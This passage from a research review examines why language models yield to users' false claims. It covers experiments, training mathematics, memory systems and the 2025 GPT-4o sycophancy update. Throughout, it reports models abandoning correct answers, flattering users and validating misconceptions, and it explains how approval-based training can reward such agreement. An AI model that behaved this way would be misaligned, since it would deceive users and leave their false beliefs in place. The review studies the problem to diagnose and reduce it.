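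Models that yielded less to users also tended to learn less from good sources. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the figures were 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, so these figures don't measure sycophancy. Opus 5 would do much better than Sonnet 5 on a test that counted only resistance to users, even though it rejected a large share of good corrections.

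#### Removing the weights behind the behaviour

The researchers then examined the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each model, they collected 512 examples of yielding to a user and estimated which weights contributed most to those answers. They left weights that mattered for ordinary questions unchanged and set 1,000 of the rest, out of billions in total, to zero.

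On new questions, Llama yielded to a user's doubt or wrong suggestion 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%. Its scores on general tests of knowledge and coding hardly changed, and zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. But Llama also became harder to correct. When it had a wrong answer and a reliable source gave the right one, the average shift towards the right answer fell from 6.14 to 2.86 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds used in Bayes' rule). The team chose the weights without using any examples of outside sources, so this is good evidence that yielding to users and accepting correction from reliable sources depend partly on the same weights.

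Sycophancy and deference to reliable sources share only some of these weights. When the team chose weights again using only examples of deference to reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 were the same. When they repeated the original selection with new examples of sycophancy, 70–85% were the same.

#### Does this rule out approval?

The experiment with the private grader is evidence against the explanation that a model works out who will see its answer and agrees to please them. It is weaker evidence against a habit of agreeing. If training on approval taught a model to agree with users, the model might keep agreeing even when no user can see the answer. The models also followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when the same claim came from a friend or stranger, which is some sign that they give users' claims extra weight.

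Tests on the two smaller models give further evidence for approval. In some prompts the user expressed only a wish, such as "I'd be pleased if you said" a particular wrong answer. A wish is not evidence about the facts, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Yet before the team removed any weights, Llama yielded to wishes 57.7% of the time, about as often as to doubts and stated beliefs, and Qwen yielded to wishes more often than to doubts and stated beliefs (73.6% against 51.3%). This is hard to explain as updating on evidence, though the models may have taken the wish as an instruction, or mentioning any option may make a model more likely to choose it. Both models are old and small, so the same comparison on the newest models would be useful.

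The two explanations can both be right. Approval may explain why users' opinions get too much weight, while the general process of updating explains how those opinions change the answer. Shapira and colleagues present their account as a complement to the work on training. They make a strong case that the two behaviours share a mechanism, but they haven't shown that approval plays no part.

### Yielding by a model that was unsure

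Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, tried to separate sycophancy from uncertainty. They asked seven models the same multiple-choice questions over and over, 100 times each for most models and 50 for GPT-5.4, and recorded how the answers were spread. They summed up the spread as entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of tries on which the model chose a given option. H is 0 if the model gives the same answer every time, and 2 bits if it divides its answers evenly among four options. The researchers then asked the model to choose between its first answer and a new, wrong option. The table shows how often models switched.

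| Subject | GPT-5.4, same answer every time | GPT-5.4, answers varied | Seven-model average, same answer every time | Seven-model average, answers varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 16.6% | 18.1% | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Medical treatment | 9.8% | 16.3% | 24.5% | 35.1% |
| Economics | 5.5% | 21.9% | 10.1% | 37.6% |
| Business | 13.9% | 29.9% | 16.2% | 29.9% |

Models switched more often when they were unsure, sometimes much more often. Llama 3.3 70B switched on 7.0% of the economics questions it had answered consistently and on 77.2% of the others. Guo and colleagues conclude that existing tests overstate sycophancy by counting cases in which the model was unsure, but the overstatement is usually small. Leaving out those cases lowers the average switching rate from 12.6% to 10.1% in economics and from 31.3% to 29.0% in diagnosis.

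Guo and colleagues call it "pure sycophancy" when a model that had answered consistently switches to a new option, which seems too strong. A model can give the same answer 100 times and be wrong. In the main experiment, the user only asked the model to consider the new option and didn't claim it was right. A model could take that as a hint, as a pupil might if a teacher asked whether she had thought about answer E. The new option was also missing from the four that the model first chose among, so a model could consistently choose B as the best of those four and still have reason to reconsider.

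In further tests, models generally switched more when the user said she believed the new answer, and more again when an attending physician or a panel of economists had suggested it. They also switched more when the wrong answer was plausible. These shifts are in the direction Bayes' rule implies, since an expert's word is better evidence and an unsure model needs less evidence to change its answer. But the models may still have shifted too much or too little. The researchers suggest that the right amount depends on the use, and that an assistant for doctors should be open to correction while one for patients should be less ready to change its answer.

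### How often models yield

Published rates of yielding run from under 1% to over 90%. Both the models and the tests differ, and a rate means little unless the reader knows how obscure the questions were and what the user said.

#### Chinese models and an instruction not to agree

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, tested Qwen-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite on 12,165 yes-or-no questions from real Chinese search queries. They ran the models with and without reasoning (working through intermediate steps before answering). The models could answer yes, no or uncertain. In some prompts, the user stated a true or false belief. In others, the researchers added an instruction not to go along with the user unless the claim was true, and to answer "uncertain" when not confident enough.

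| Model and prompt | Correct | Wrong | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: no belief stated | 61.3% | 29.3% | 9.5% |
| False belief | 56.1% | 41.4% | 2.5% |
| False belief, with instruction | 63.3% | 33.5% | 3.2% |
| True belief | 71.0% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| True belief, with instruction | 64.4% | 31.3% | 4.4% |
| Doubao, reasoning off: no belief stated | 44.3% | 12.5% | 43.2% |
| False belief | 42.1% | 21.6% | 36.3% |
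| False belief, with instruction | 37.8% | 12.3% | 50.0% |
| True belief | 52.7% | 15.5% | 31.8% |
| True belief, with instruction | 42.5% | 10.2% | 47.3% |

For Qwen with reasoning on, the instruction reduced the effect of the user's belief on the share of correct answers from 15 percentage points to about 1. But Qwen's accuracy rose by 7.2 points when the user was wrong and fell by 6.6 when she was right. If users were right as often as wrong, the instruction would have barely changed overall accuracy. Shapira and colleagues found the same trade-off by other means.

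Doubao with reasoning off gave fewer wrong answers after the instruction, but also fewer correct ones, because it answered "uncertain" more often. This may be because the instruction, unlike the other prompts, spelled out when to answer "uncertain". If a model has the right answer but says "uncertain", it has not corrected the user's false belief.

These figures also show how easily ordinary instability can be mistaken for sycophancy. With reasoning off, DeepSeek's share of correct answers fell from 51.5% to 47.4% when the user stated a false belief. It also fell, to 48.1%, when the user stated the true answer, so most of the first drop can't be deference. Even when the user stated no belief, the models got only 44% to 63% of the questions right, which suggests that many of the questions were obscure or ambiguous.

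#### False claims from an expert

In *PARROT*, Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions twice, once plainly and once with a false claim from a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician who was confident that a wrong option was correct. GPT-4 gave the expert's wrong answer 80% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 11% and GPT-5 4%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

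Even the 4% overstates how often GPT-5 yielded, because on 35 of the 47 questions where it gave the expert's wrong answer, it had already given that answer before the expert spoke. It switched to the expert's answer on only 12 questions, or 0.9%, while GPT-4 switched on 920, or 71%. The format also matters, since on 100 harder questions that the models answered in their own words, GPT-5 went along with the false claim 14% of the time.

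Çelebi and colleagues also compared two small Qwen3.5 models before and after the later stages of training, and both followed false claims less afterwards. This fits the view that some deference comes from a general tendency to use what is in the prompt, and that later training doesn't have to increase it.

#### The same false claim fifty times

Jordan Rodriguez and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested how models respond when a user keeps repeating a false claim. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes their experiment, which appeared in *Scientific Reports*. They wrote 100 false statements, from "Cheese is green" to the claim that coffee stunts growth, and repeated each one 50 times in a conversation with each of seven models. ChatGPT 3.5 affirmed 3 of the 100 statements at the first prompt and 18 at the fiftieth, and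 it affirmed them in 12.3% of all its replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 0.08%, or four of 5,000 replies.

By Bayes' rule, the fiftieth repetition of a statement should add almost no evidence, so the rise in ChatGPT 3.5's affirmation rate is a clear failure. Some of the affirmations weren't agreement, though, because the researchers also counted replies that rejected the false statement but added another significant falsehood. Models sometimes alternated between accepting and rejecting a false statement, so a user who stopped just after the model accepted it would leave with the wrong answer.

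The team also tested the models with 33 increasingly hostile prompts. According to University of Arizona News' *Study*, DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the most persuadable, mostly because it gave sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't reliably interpret. Four of the seven models corrected all their errors when shown them again in a fresh conversation, which suggests that conversational pressure, rather than a lack of knowledge, caused many of those errors. All seven models are well out of date.

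#### Newer results

Shapira and colleagues tested the newest models with published rates in any of these studies, and developers have released others since. News reports in November 2026 described a study of 15 models by UNESCO and University College London. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* (2026) reports that every model eventually gave up accurate answers about the climate after users pushed back. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports that they did so at the first sign of resistance. The two reports differ on how readily the models yielded, and a count of models that yielded doesn't show how often each one did.

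In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, by contrast, all the models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rejected eleven vaccine myths, even when the user posed as a convinced believer. These myths are famous and widely rebutted, so a model has strong grounds for rejecting them. Consistent with this, the Arizona team found that models yielded more on obscure topics.

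It isn't clear whether the problem is shrinking. It fell sharply from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in Çelebi and colleagues' test. But Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports on a Stanford study that retested known weaknesses of language models over the years. Almost half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had grown, including agreeing with users. A model can improve on multiple-choice questions with a planted expert and still become more agreeable in ordinary conversation.

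### Stored memories and user profiles

Many chat products now have a memory system that picks out short statements about the user from past conversations, stores them and adds them to later prompts. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells the model that 115 degrees is the most a knee can normally bend. The system stores this as the user's belief. When the user later asks for the normal range, the model picks 0–115 degrees instead of the correct 0–135.

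The researchers had models write conversations in which a user expressed a misconception about science or medicine. They then asked the related question, giving either the whole conversation or only the notes one of three commercial memory systems had made from it. The table shows how often each model gave the wrong answer that matched the user's belief.

| Model | Whole conversation | Mem0 | MemOS | Zep |
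|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.9% | 7.8% | 6.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.1% | 10.2% | 7.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 7.1% | 17.9% | 14.2% | 13.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6.5% | 11.5% | 10.2% | 12.4% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 9.1% | 10.0% | 8.5% | 10.7% |

Notes nearly always did more harm than the full conversation, though for most models the difference was a few percentage points. GPT-5.2 gave the matching wrong answer 4.8% of the time even with no earlier conversation, so ordinary error accounts for most of its rate. Bensal and colleagues also report an increase from 1.6% to 40.2% for Sonnet 4.6, but that result comes from moral dilemmas.

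They attribute most of the problem to the note-taking, which tends to keep the user's claim and lose the model's objection. A note that the mother believes the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer could resurface months after a model had corrected her. With Mem0, GPT-5.2's rate was lower when the user had accepted the correction during the conversation (3.4%) than when the user had rejected it (6.2%). When the user had been right, accurate notes helped GPT-5.2 go from a wrong answer to the right one in 38% to 43% of cases, about as often as the full conversation did (40%).

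Those conversations were artificial. *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* (Zewe) describes a study in which researchers at MIT and Penn State University had 38 people talk to a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. Access to this conversation history made four of the five models tested more agreeable, and a condensed profile of the user had the largest effect. The study covered personal advice and politics, so it can't show how often a profile leads a model to accept a false factual claim. Made-up conversations with no information about the user also made some models more agreeable, so a conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content.

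## Why training on approval favours agreement

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that developers train models on people's approval, and people approve of replies that agree with them. The argument has three premises:

1. Raters somewhat prefer replies that match their own views, or the views of the user whose request they are judging.
2. A reward model trained on those choices learns to give such replies higher scores.
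3. Training the chat model to earn higher scores enlarges the preference, so a slight lean among raters becomes a habit in the model.

The premises explain factual sycophancy only if they hold for users who are wrong, since agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. Much of the early evidence didn't separate these two groups of users.

### What raters choose

The evidence cited most often comes from Sharma and colleagues, who did more than test models with misattributed poems. They also took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was more polite and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which predicts the worker's choice from the features:

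P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if reply A has more of that feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they are equal. Each α is the weight the workers seem to give the feature, and the function σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns the total into a probability. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that were not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

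Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which reply a worker chose. The effect was small, since no feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Workers also preferred truthful replies. The regression controls for truthfulness only as GPT-4 judged it, so if GPT-4 missed errors, some of the apparent preference for agreement could be a preference for correct answers in cases where the user was right.

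In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta addressed this problem by having an AI grader judge whether each user's claim was valid before judging the reply. They studied HH-RLHF and two other datasets: Chatbot Arena, where visitors to a website vote between two models' replies, and Community Alignment, where annotators in five countries choose among four replies. In the table, a reply "wrongly agreed" if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

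| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Only the preferred reply wrongly agreed | Only the other reply wrongly agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 10.9% | 8.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 6.6% | 6.5% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. The gaps for wrong agreement are only 0.1 to 2.3 percentage points, partly because in at least 80% of comparisons both replies wrongly agreed or neither did. A reward model can learn little about wrong agreement from those comparisons. Where only one reply wrongly agreed, raters preferred it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. Where the two replies differed in agreeableness, raters preferred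 the more agreeable one 59%, 59% and 52% of the time. So in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, raters favoured wrong agreement nearly as much as agreement in general.

The averages also hide large differences. When users made false claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable reply won by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but lost by 2.3 in Community Alignment. Community Alignment's American annotators favoured agreement with false factual claims by 10.1 points, though that figure is based on only 375 comparisons.

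Raters also disliked replies that challenged a valid claim. This is reasonable, but if most users in a dataset are right, a reward model can learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with users who are wrong.

A study of advice suggests that raters may also fail to reward correction. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared preferred and rejected replies to 1,445 requests for advice. The preferred replies more often validated the user's feelings (38% against 33%) and more often hedged or made vague suggestions (58% against 54%), but they were about as likely to accept the user's framing of the problem (18% against 19%). A random sample of 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF showed the same pattern. Requests for advice have no single correct answer, so this is only indirect evidence about how raters treat factual errors. If they treat false premises the same way, a model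 would gain nothing by telling the mother that her activity rests on a mistake, and if it did tell her, it would gain a little by hedging.

### What the reward model learns

Developers usually turn choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which says that the chance of one reply beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the reward. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible. If raters prefer agreeing replies to correcting ones in 60% of comparisons, the odds are 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, and the reward for agreeing is higher by ln 1.5, about 0.405.

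Sharma and colleagues used 266 misconceptions to test the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. A persuasive sycophantic reply scored higher than a bare denial 95% of the time. The comparison favoured the sycophantic replies, which gave detailed arguments and were the best of 4,096 attempts, whereas one of the denials read, in full, "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me". When the truthful reply also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher. The sycophantic reply did best on the hardest misconceptions, where it scored higher 45% of the time. A reward model can therefore favour a correction over agreement if the correction explains the error, much as a refutation text does.

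Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested several public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The second premise therefore holds for a large minority of false beliefs, while for the rest the reward favours correction.

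Reward models do not seem to favour flattery more than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote replies to 100 opinionated questions, such as whether modern art is lazy, to be effusively agreeable. Human judges and four reward models both preferred the effusive version about half the time, although the humans and reward models often disagreed about individual replies. Large chat models acting as judges preferred it about 75–85% of the time. Many developers now use AI judges in place of some human raters, and on this evidence that could make sycophancy worse.

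### How training enlarges a small preference

In its simplest form, preference training maximises

average reward − β × KL(π, π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained model and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the replies y that the trained model writes. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one reply to another must bring no gain. This requires r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) to be the same for every reply, and solving for π gives

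π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", since the probabilities still have to add up to 1. The trained model is the starting model with every reply reweighted by the exponential of its reward. If all agreeing replies earn one score and all correcting replies another, the formula reduces to

new odds of agreeing = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, but the odds are multiplied by how much raters like a reply instead of by the evidence for the claim.

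An example with invented numbers shows how large the exponential's effect can be. Suppose that raters prefer agreement in 60% of comparisons, that the starting model agrees with a particular false belief 20% of the time, and that β is 0.2. The old odds of agreement are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The multiplier is exp(0.405 / 0.2), or 1.5⁵, which is about 7.6. The new odds are about 1.9, so the trained model agrees about 65% of the time. The next table keeps the same starting model and varies the raters' preference and the penalty.

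| Agreement wins | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of comparisons | 14% | 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 55% | 23% | 27% | 41% |
| 58% | 26% | 32% | 56% |
| 60% | 27% | 36% | 65% |

The rows for 55% and 58% correspond to the rates at which wrong agreement won in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF. With a weak penalty, even preferences that small could at least double the rate of agreement. The top row shows that the same training nearly eliminates agreement if raters lean against it. Real training only approximates this optimum, and a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, so the table can't be used to predict what will happen to any particular model.

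The effect also depends on how often the starting model agrees with the false belief. If it did so only 1% of the time, the multiplier of 7.6 would raise this to just 7%. Preference training should therefore do the most harm where the starting model already gives inconsistent answers, as it might on an obscure point of anatomy.

#### The general condition

Real replies vary in quality, so agreeing replies don't all earn the same score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia proved a general condition for the ideal case above. Training increases agreement with a false belief if and only if

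average of exp(r/β) over agreeing replies > average of exp(r/β) over correcting replies

where both averages are over replies from the starting model. When the penalty is strong and training changes little, the condition reduces to comparing the two average rewards. When the penalty is weak, the exponential gives enormous weight to the few best replies, and the answer can flip.

For example, suppose every correction scores 1, nine in ten agreeing replies score 0, and the other one in ten are charming enough to score 2. Agreeing replies then average 0.2. With β at 1, training lowers the rate of agreement from 20% to 13%. With β at 0.2, training raises it from 20% to 79%, because the model learns to write the charming replies. It is therefore not enough to check that a reward model scores corrections higher on average.

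The paper also proposes a fix, which is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = β · ln(average of exp(r/β) over agreeing replies / average of exp(r/β) over correcting replies)

or zero if that is negative. In the first example λ is 0.405, exactly the reward gap, and the trained model agrees 20% of the time, as it did at the start. Of all the trained models that agree no more than the starting model does, this one departs least from what ordinary preference training would have produced.

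The three researchers derived this correction but did not train a model with it. It requires a detector that recognises even implicit agreement, such as when a model simply supplies the mother's activity. It also requires identifying which users are wrong, and it does not remove any sycophancy the model had before preference training.

### Tests of the third premise

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested the prediction with best-of-N sampling, which generates N replies to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. They had already sorted the prompts by whether the reward favoured agreement or correction. As N grew, the chosen replies became more sycophantic where the reward favoured agreement and less so where it favoured correction, as predicted.

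Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment on training itself, using an AI judge to supply the reward. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write grading instructions for each. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, one with a judge that favoured the value and one with a judge that favoured its opposite. The difference in wrong agreement between the two sets of copies grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 1.1 after 250 and 3.0 after 1,000, by which point all 20 values showed a difference in the expected direction. Twenty values picked at random had effects in both directions. Training therefore amplified the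 judge's preference, but the effect was modest even for values picked to produce it.

Results from full-scale training are mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 became more likely during reinforcement learning to repeat users' mistakes and to slant its feedback towards what users liked. But when they used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier Claude, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes less often, and less often still when they added a request for truthful answers to the conversation that the reward model scored.

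The strongest challenge to the third premise comes from Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They used three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. One of their tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer about mathematics or medicine after the user disputed it:

| Model | Base model | After example replies | After preference training | Final model |
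|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

Preference training made two of the three models less sycophantic about facts. Across tests of facts, opinions and advice, it increased sycophancy in four of nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest rise in agreement with opinions at any late stage of training was 11.7 points, in OLMo 3. That rise came from a final round of training on answers that a program can check, which does not involve anyone's approval.

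Yang and colleagues conclude that most sycophancy is in place before preference training begins, which seems right for these models. However, many of the example replies came from other models that had already been through preference training, so approval may have entered through those replies. The team also measured how strongly each training dataset activated a pattern inside the model linked to sycophancy, and the top four datasets for every model consisted of example replies. This is weaker evidence, because the team derived the pattern from agreement with opinions, and the top datasets were full of words like "pleased" and "glad", so the pattern may partly measure cheerfulness.

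The results are compatible with the mathematics, in which training amplifies whichever kind of reply the reward favours. If the reward favours correction on 60–70% of false beliefs, preference training could reduce factual sycophancy overall while increasing it on the rest. This makes the usual explanation much less general. Approval training can produce factual sycophancy, but whether it does depends on the raters, the questions and the starting model.

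### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of approval training going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

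OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

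The formula shows how an added signal could do this. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the main reward favours correction by 0.3 and that β is 0.2. Training would then reduce a model's rate of agreement from 20% to 5%. If a thumbs signal favouring agreement by 0.5 is added, the total reward favours agreement by 0.2 and the model would instead end up agreeing 40% of the time, even though neither signal is extreme.

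OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem. The results of its automated tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Users in a small trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. But the trial relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These measured approval, as the training had, so a model that had learned to win approval would naturally do well.

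Other evidence suggests that training on thumbs ratings risks favouring agreement. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that Claude's users gave favourable ratings to conversations that could undermine their judgement. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people rated sycophantic replies higher in quality and were more willing to use sycophantic models again.

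The episode is good evidence that a change in rewards can make a model more sycophantic within one update. It is less clear how much the thumbs data contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and published no results for each one separately. OpenAI's account also concerns flattery and emotional validation more than false facts. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. But long-term satisfaction is still a different target from correcting misconceptions, since a user can be satisfied for years with a false explanation of the seasons.

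### Other explanations

Models may agree with users simply because they imitate people. In Yang and colleagues' test, base models gave up correct answers 59% to 78% of the time before any training on human ratings. This was probably partly because base models are poor at holding a conversation, and may also have reflected a general tendency to update on whatever the prompt contains. Imitating ordinary people also doesn't explain the advice data well. Cheng and colleagues found that models validated the user in 72% of replies to general requests for advice, compared with 22% of human replies, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%. It is more plausible that models imitate other assistants. A model trained on example replies from an agreeable model will learn to be agreeable without being rewarded for it.

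Another possibility is that models learn to do what users ask. The mother asked for an activity, and a reply that supplies one follows her instructions. This explains well why models accept false premises without comment, including the illogical drug requests that Chen and colleagues sent to models that had the knowledge to reject them. It explains less well why a model gives the right date and then abandons it when she types "I think it's June", since she has not asked it to do anything. Both behaviours could also come from preference training, because raters reward replies that complete the task.

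Finally, raters may want the truth and fail to recognise it. Only one of the 49 trainee teachers in Atwood and Atwood's study could explain the seasons in writing. If developers had hired the other 48 as raters, many would have marked down a correct explanation as a mistake. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers pairs of replies to misconceptions, one sycophantic and one explaining the truth, and didn't let them look anything up. The workers usually preferred the truthful reply, but less often as the misconceptions became harder.

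Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture that the problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, because she will favour the one that matches her own belief. If so, hiring separate raters would help with errors peculiar to one person, but much less with common misconceptions, such as those about the seasons, which a second rater probably shares.

Ignorance can't fully explain the bias, because raters also respond to the user's manner. When users made valid claims in Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable reply had a margin of 21.8 points if the user seemed hostile to disagreement and 13.4 points if the user seemed open to it. The other two datasets showed the same pattern. These claims contained no error for raters to miss, so raters may have been reacting to how the user would take a challenge. Messages from hostile users may differ in other ways too, and an AI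 grader judged the hostility. But if the pattern is real, giving raters time and reference books would remove only some of the bias, because a rater who knows that the Earth's tilt causes the seasons might still mark down a reply that says so to an irritable user.

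## What users believe after a model agrees or corrects unclearly

If a model gives the mother her class activity without correcting her distance theory, she may end the conversation more confident in the theory, or she may be as confident as before and have only missed a chance to find out that she was wrong. We can't distinguish these outcomes by counting how often models agree, but a few experiments have measured what people believe after talking to a chatbot.

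### Novices with an agreeable chatbot

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues asked 24 undergraduates to fix two poorly performing machine-learning programs with a chatbot's help. One predicted incomes and the other the quality of wine. The researchers had planted four errors in each, such as unshuffled data or a setting that made the program too simple. The students knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. Before opening the chatbot, they wrote down what they thought was wrong, and the researchers encouraged them to raise those ideas with it.

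Each student used one chatbot for the first program and a different one for the second. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. Another model, which had the solutions, read each message and passed the chatbot a list of the student's likely misconceptions. The researchers instructed one chatbot to go along with the student's ideas. The other had no such instruction and tended to correct the listed misconceptions.

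Students had 10 to 15 minutes per program. With the corrective chatbot, they achieved on average 49% of the improvement possible from fixing all the planted errors. With the agreeable chatbot, they achieved 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Results with the agreeable chatbot varied so widely that some students must have made their programs worse.

Bo and colleagues measured students' beliefs by having them rate 12 statements about the program before and after using the chatbot, on a scale from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). They calculated each student's average confidence in the right direction and counted the statements on which the student leaned the right way. If a student rates a false statement at 60 beforehand and 10 afterwards, her confidence score for it improves from −60 to −10, but the count doesn't change because she still leans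 the wrong way.

After adjustment for students' starting scores, the confidence score ended about 22 points lower with the agreeable chatbot than with the corrective one, though the gap seems to have been much smaller among students who often used AI. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.62, meaning that if the chatbots had the same effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 62% of the time). So the corrective chatbot seems to have helped mainly by making students less sure of their wrong ideas. Neither chatbot significantly changed students' confidence in ideas that were already correct.

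Bo and colleagues' data support the claim that sycophancy can leave misconceptions uncorrected, which is weaker than their conclusion that it can reinforce them. Beliefs that were wrong at the start improved with the corrective chatbot and showed no reliable change in either direction with the agreeable one. A study of 24 people could easily miss a small effect, so the agreeable chatbot may still have made some students surer of their mistakes.

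The students brought misconceptions to both chatbots at about the same rate and followed their advice about equally often, but the advice differed. One student asked the agreeable chatbot about a problem the program didn't have, received irrelevant code, and spent several turns trying to make it run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

When the researchers asked whether the chatbots had differed, 71% of the students missed the difference in agreeableness: 12 saw no difference and 5 mentioned something else, such as formatting or tone. Only 7 described anything like agreeableness. Ratings of helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly between the chatbots. The students did think their program had improved more with the corrective chatbot, and that this chatbot had offered more alternatives, so they had some sense of the outcome.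 But one student who did worse with the agreeable chatbot blamed this on having asked it poor questions.

The experiment probably exaggerates the difference between two ordinary models. An ordinary chatbot doesn't receive a list of its user's misconceptions, and few developers tell a chatbot to agree with everything. The experiment also steered students towards stating their theories. Some would rather have asked an open question, such as what was wrong with the code, which would have given the model no theory to agree with.

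### Examples that fit the user's guess

A chatbot can make someone surer of a wrong idea without saying anything false. Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths demonstrate this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, using a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 obeyed a secret rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples and hearing whether those obeyed it too. Most people proposed triples that fitted their own guess. Someone who suspected "increasing even numbers" would try 8-10-12, hear that it obeyed the rule, and grow more confident. But the rule was "increasing numbers", so they could discover their mistake only by trying a triple that didn't fit their guess, such as 1-2-3.

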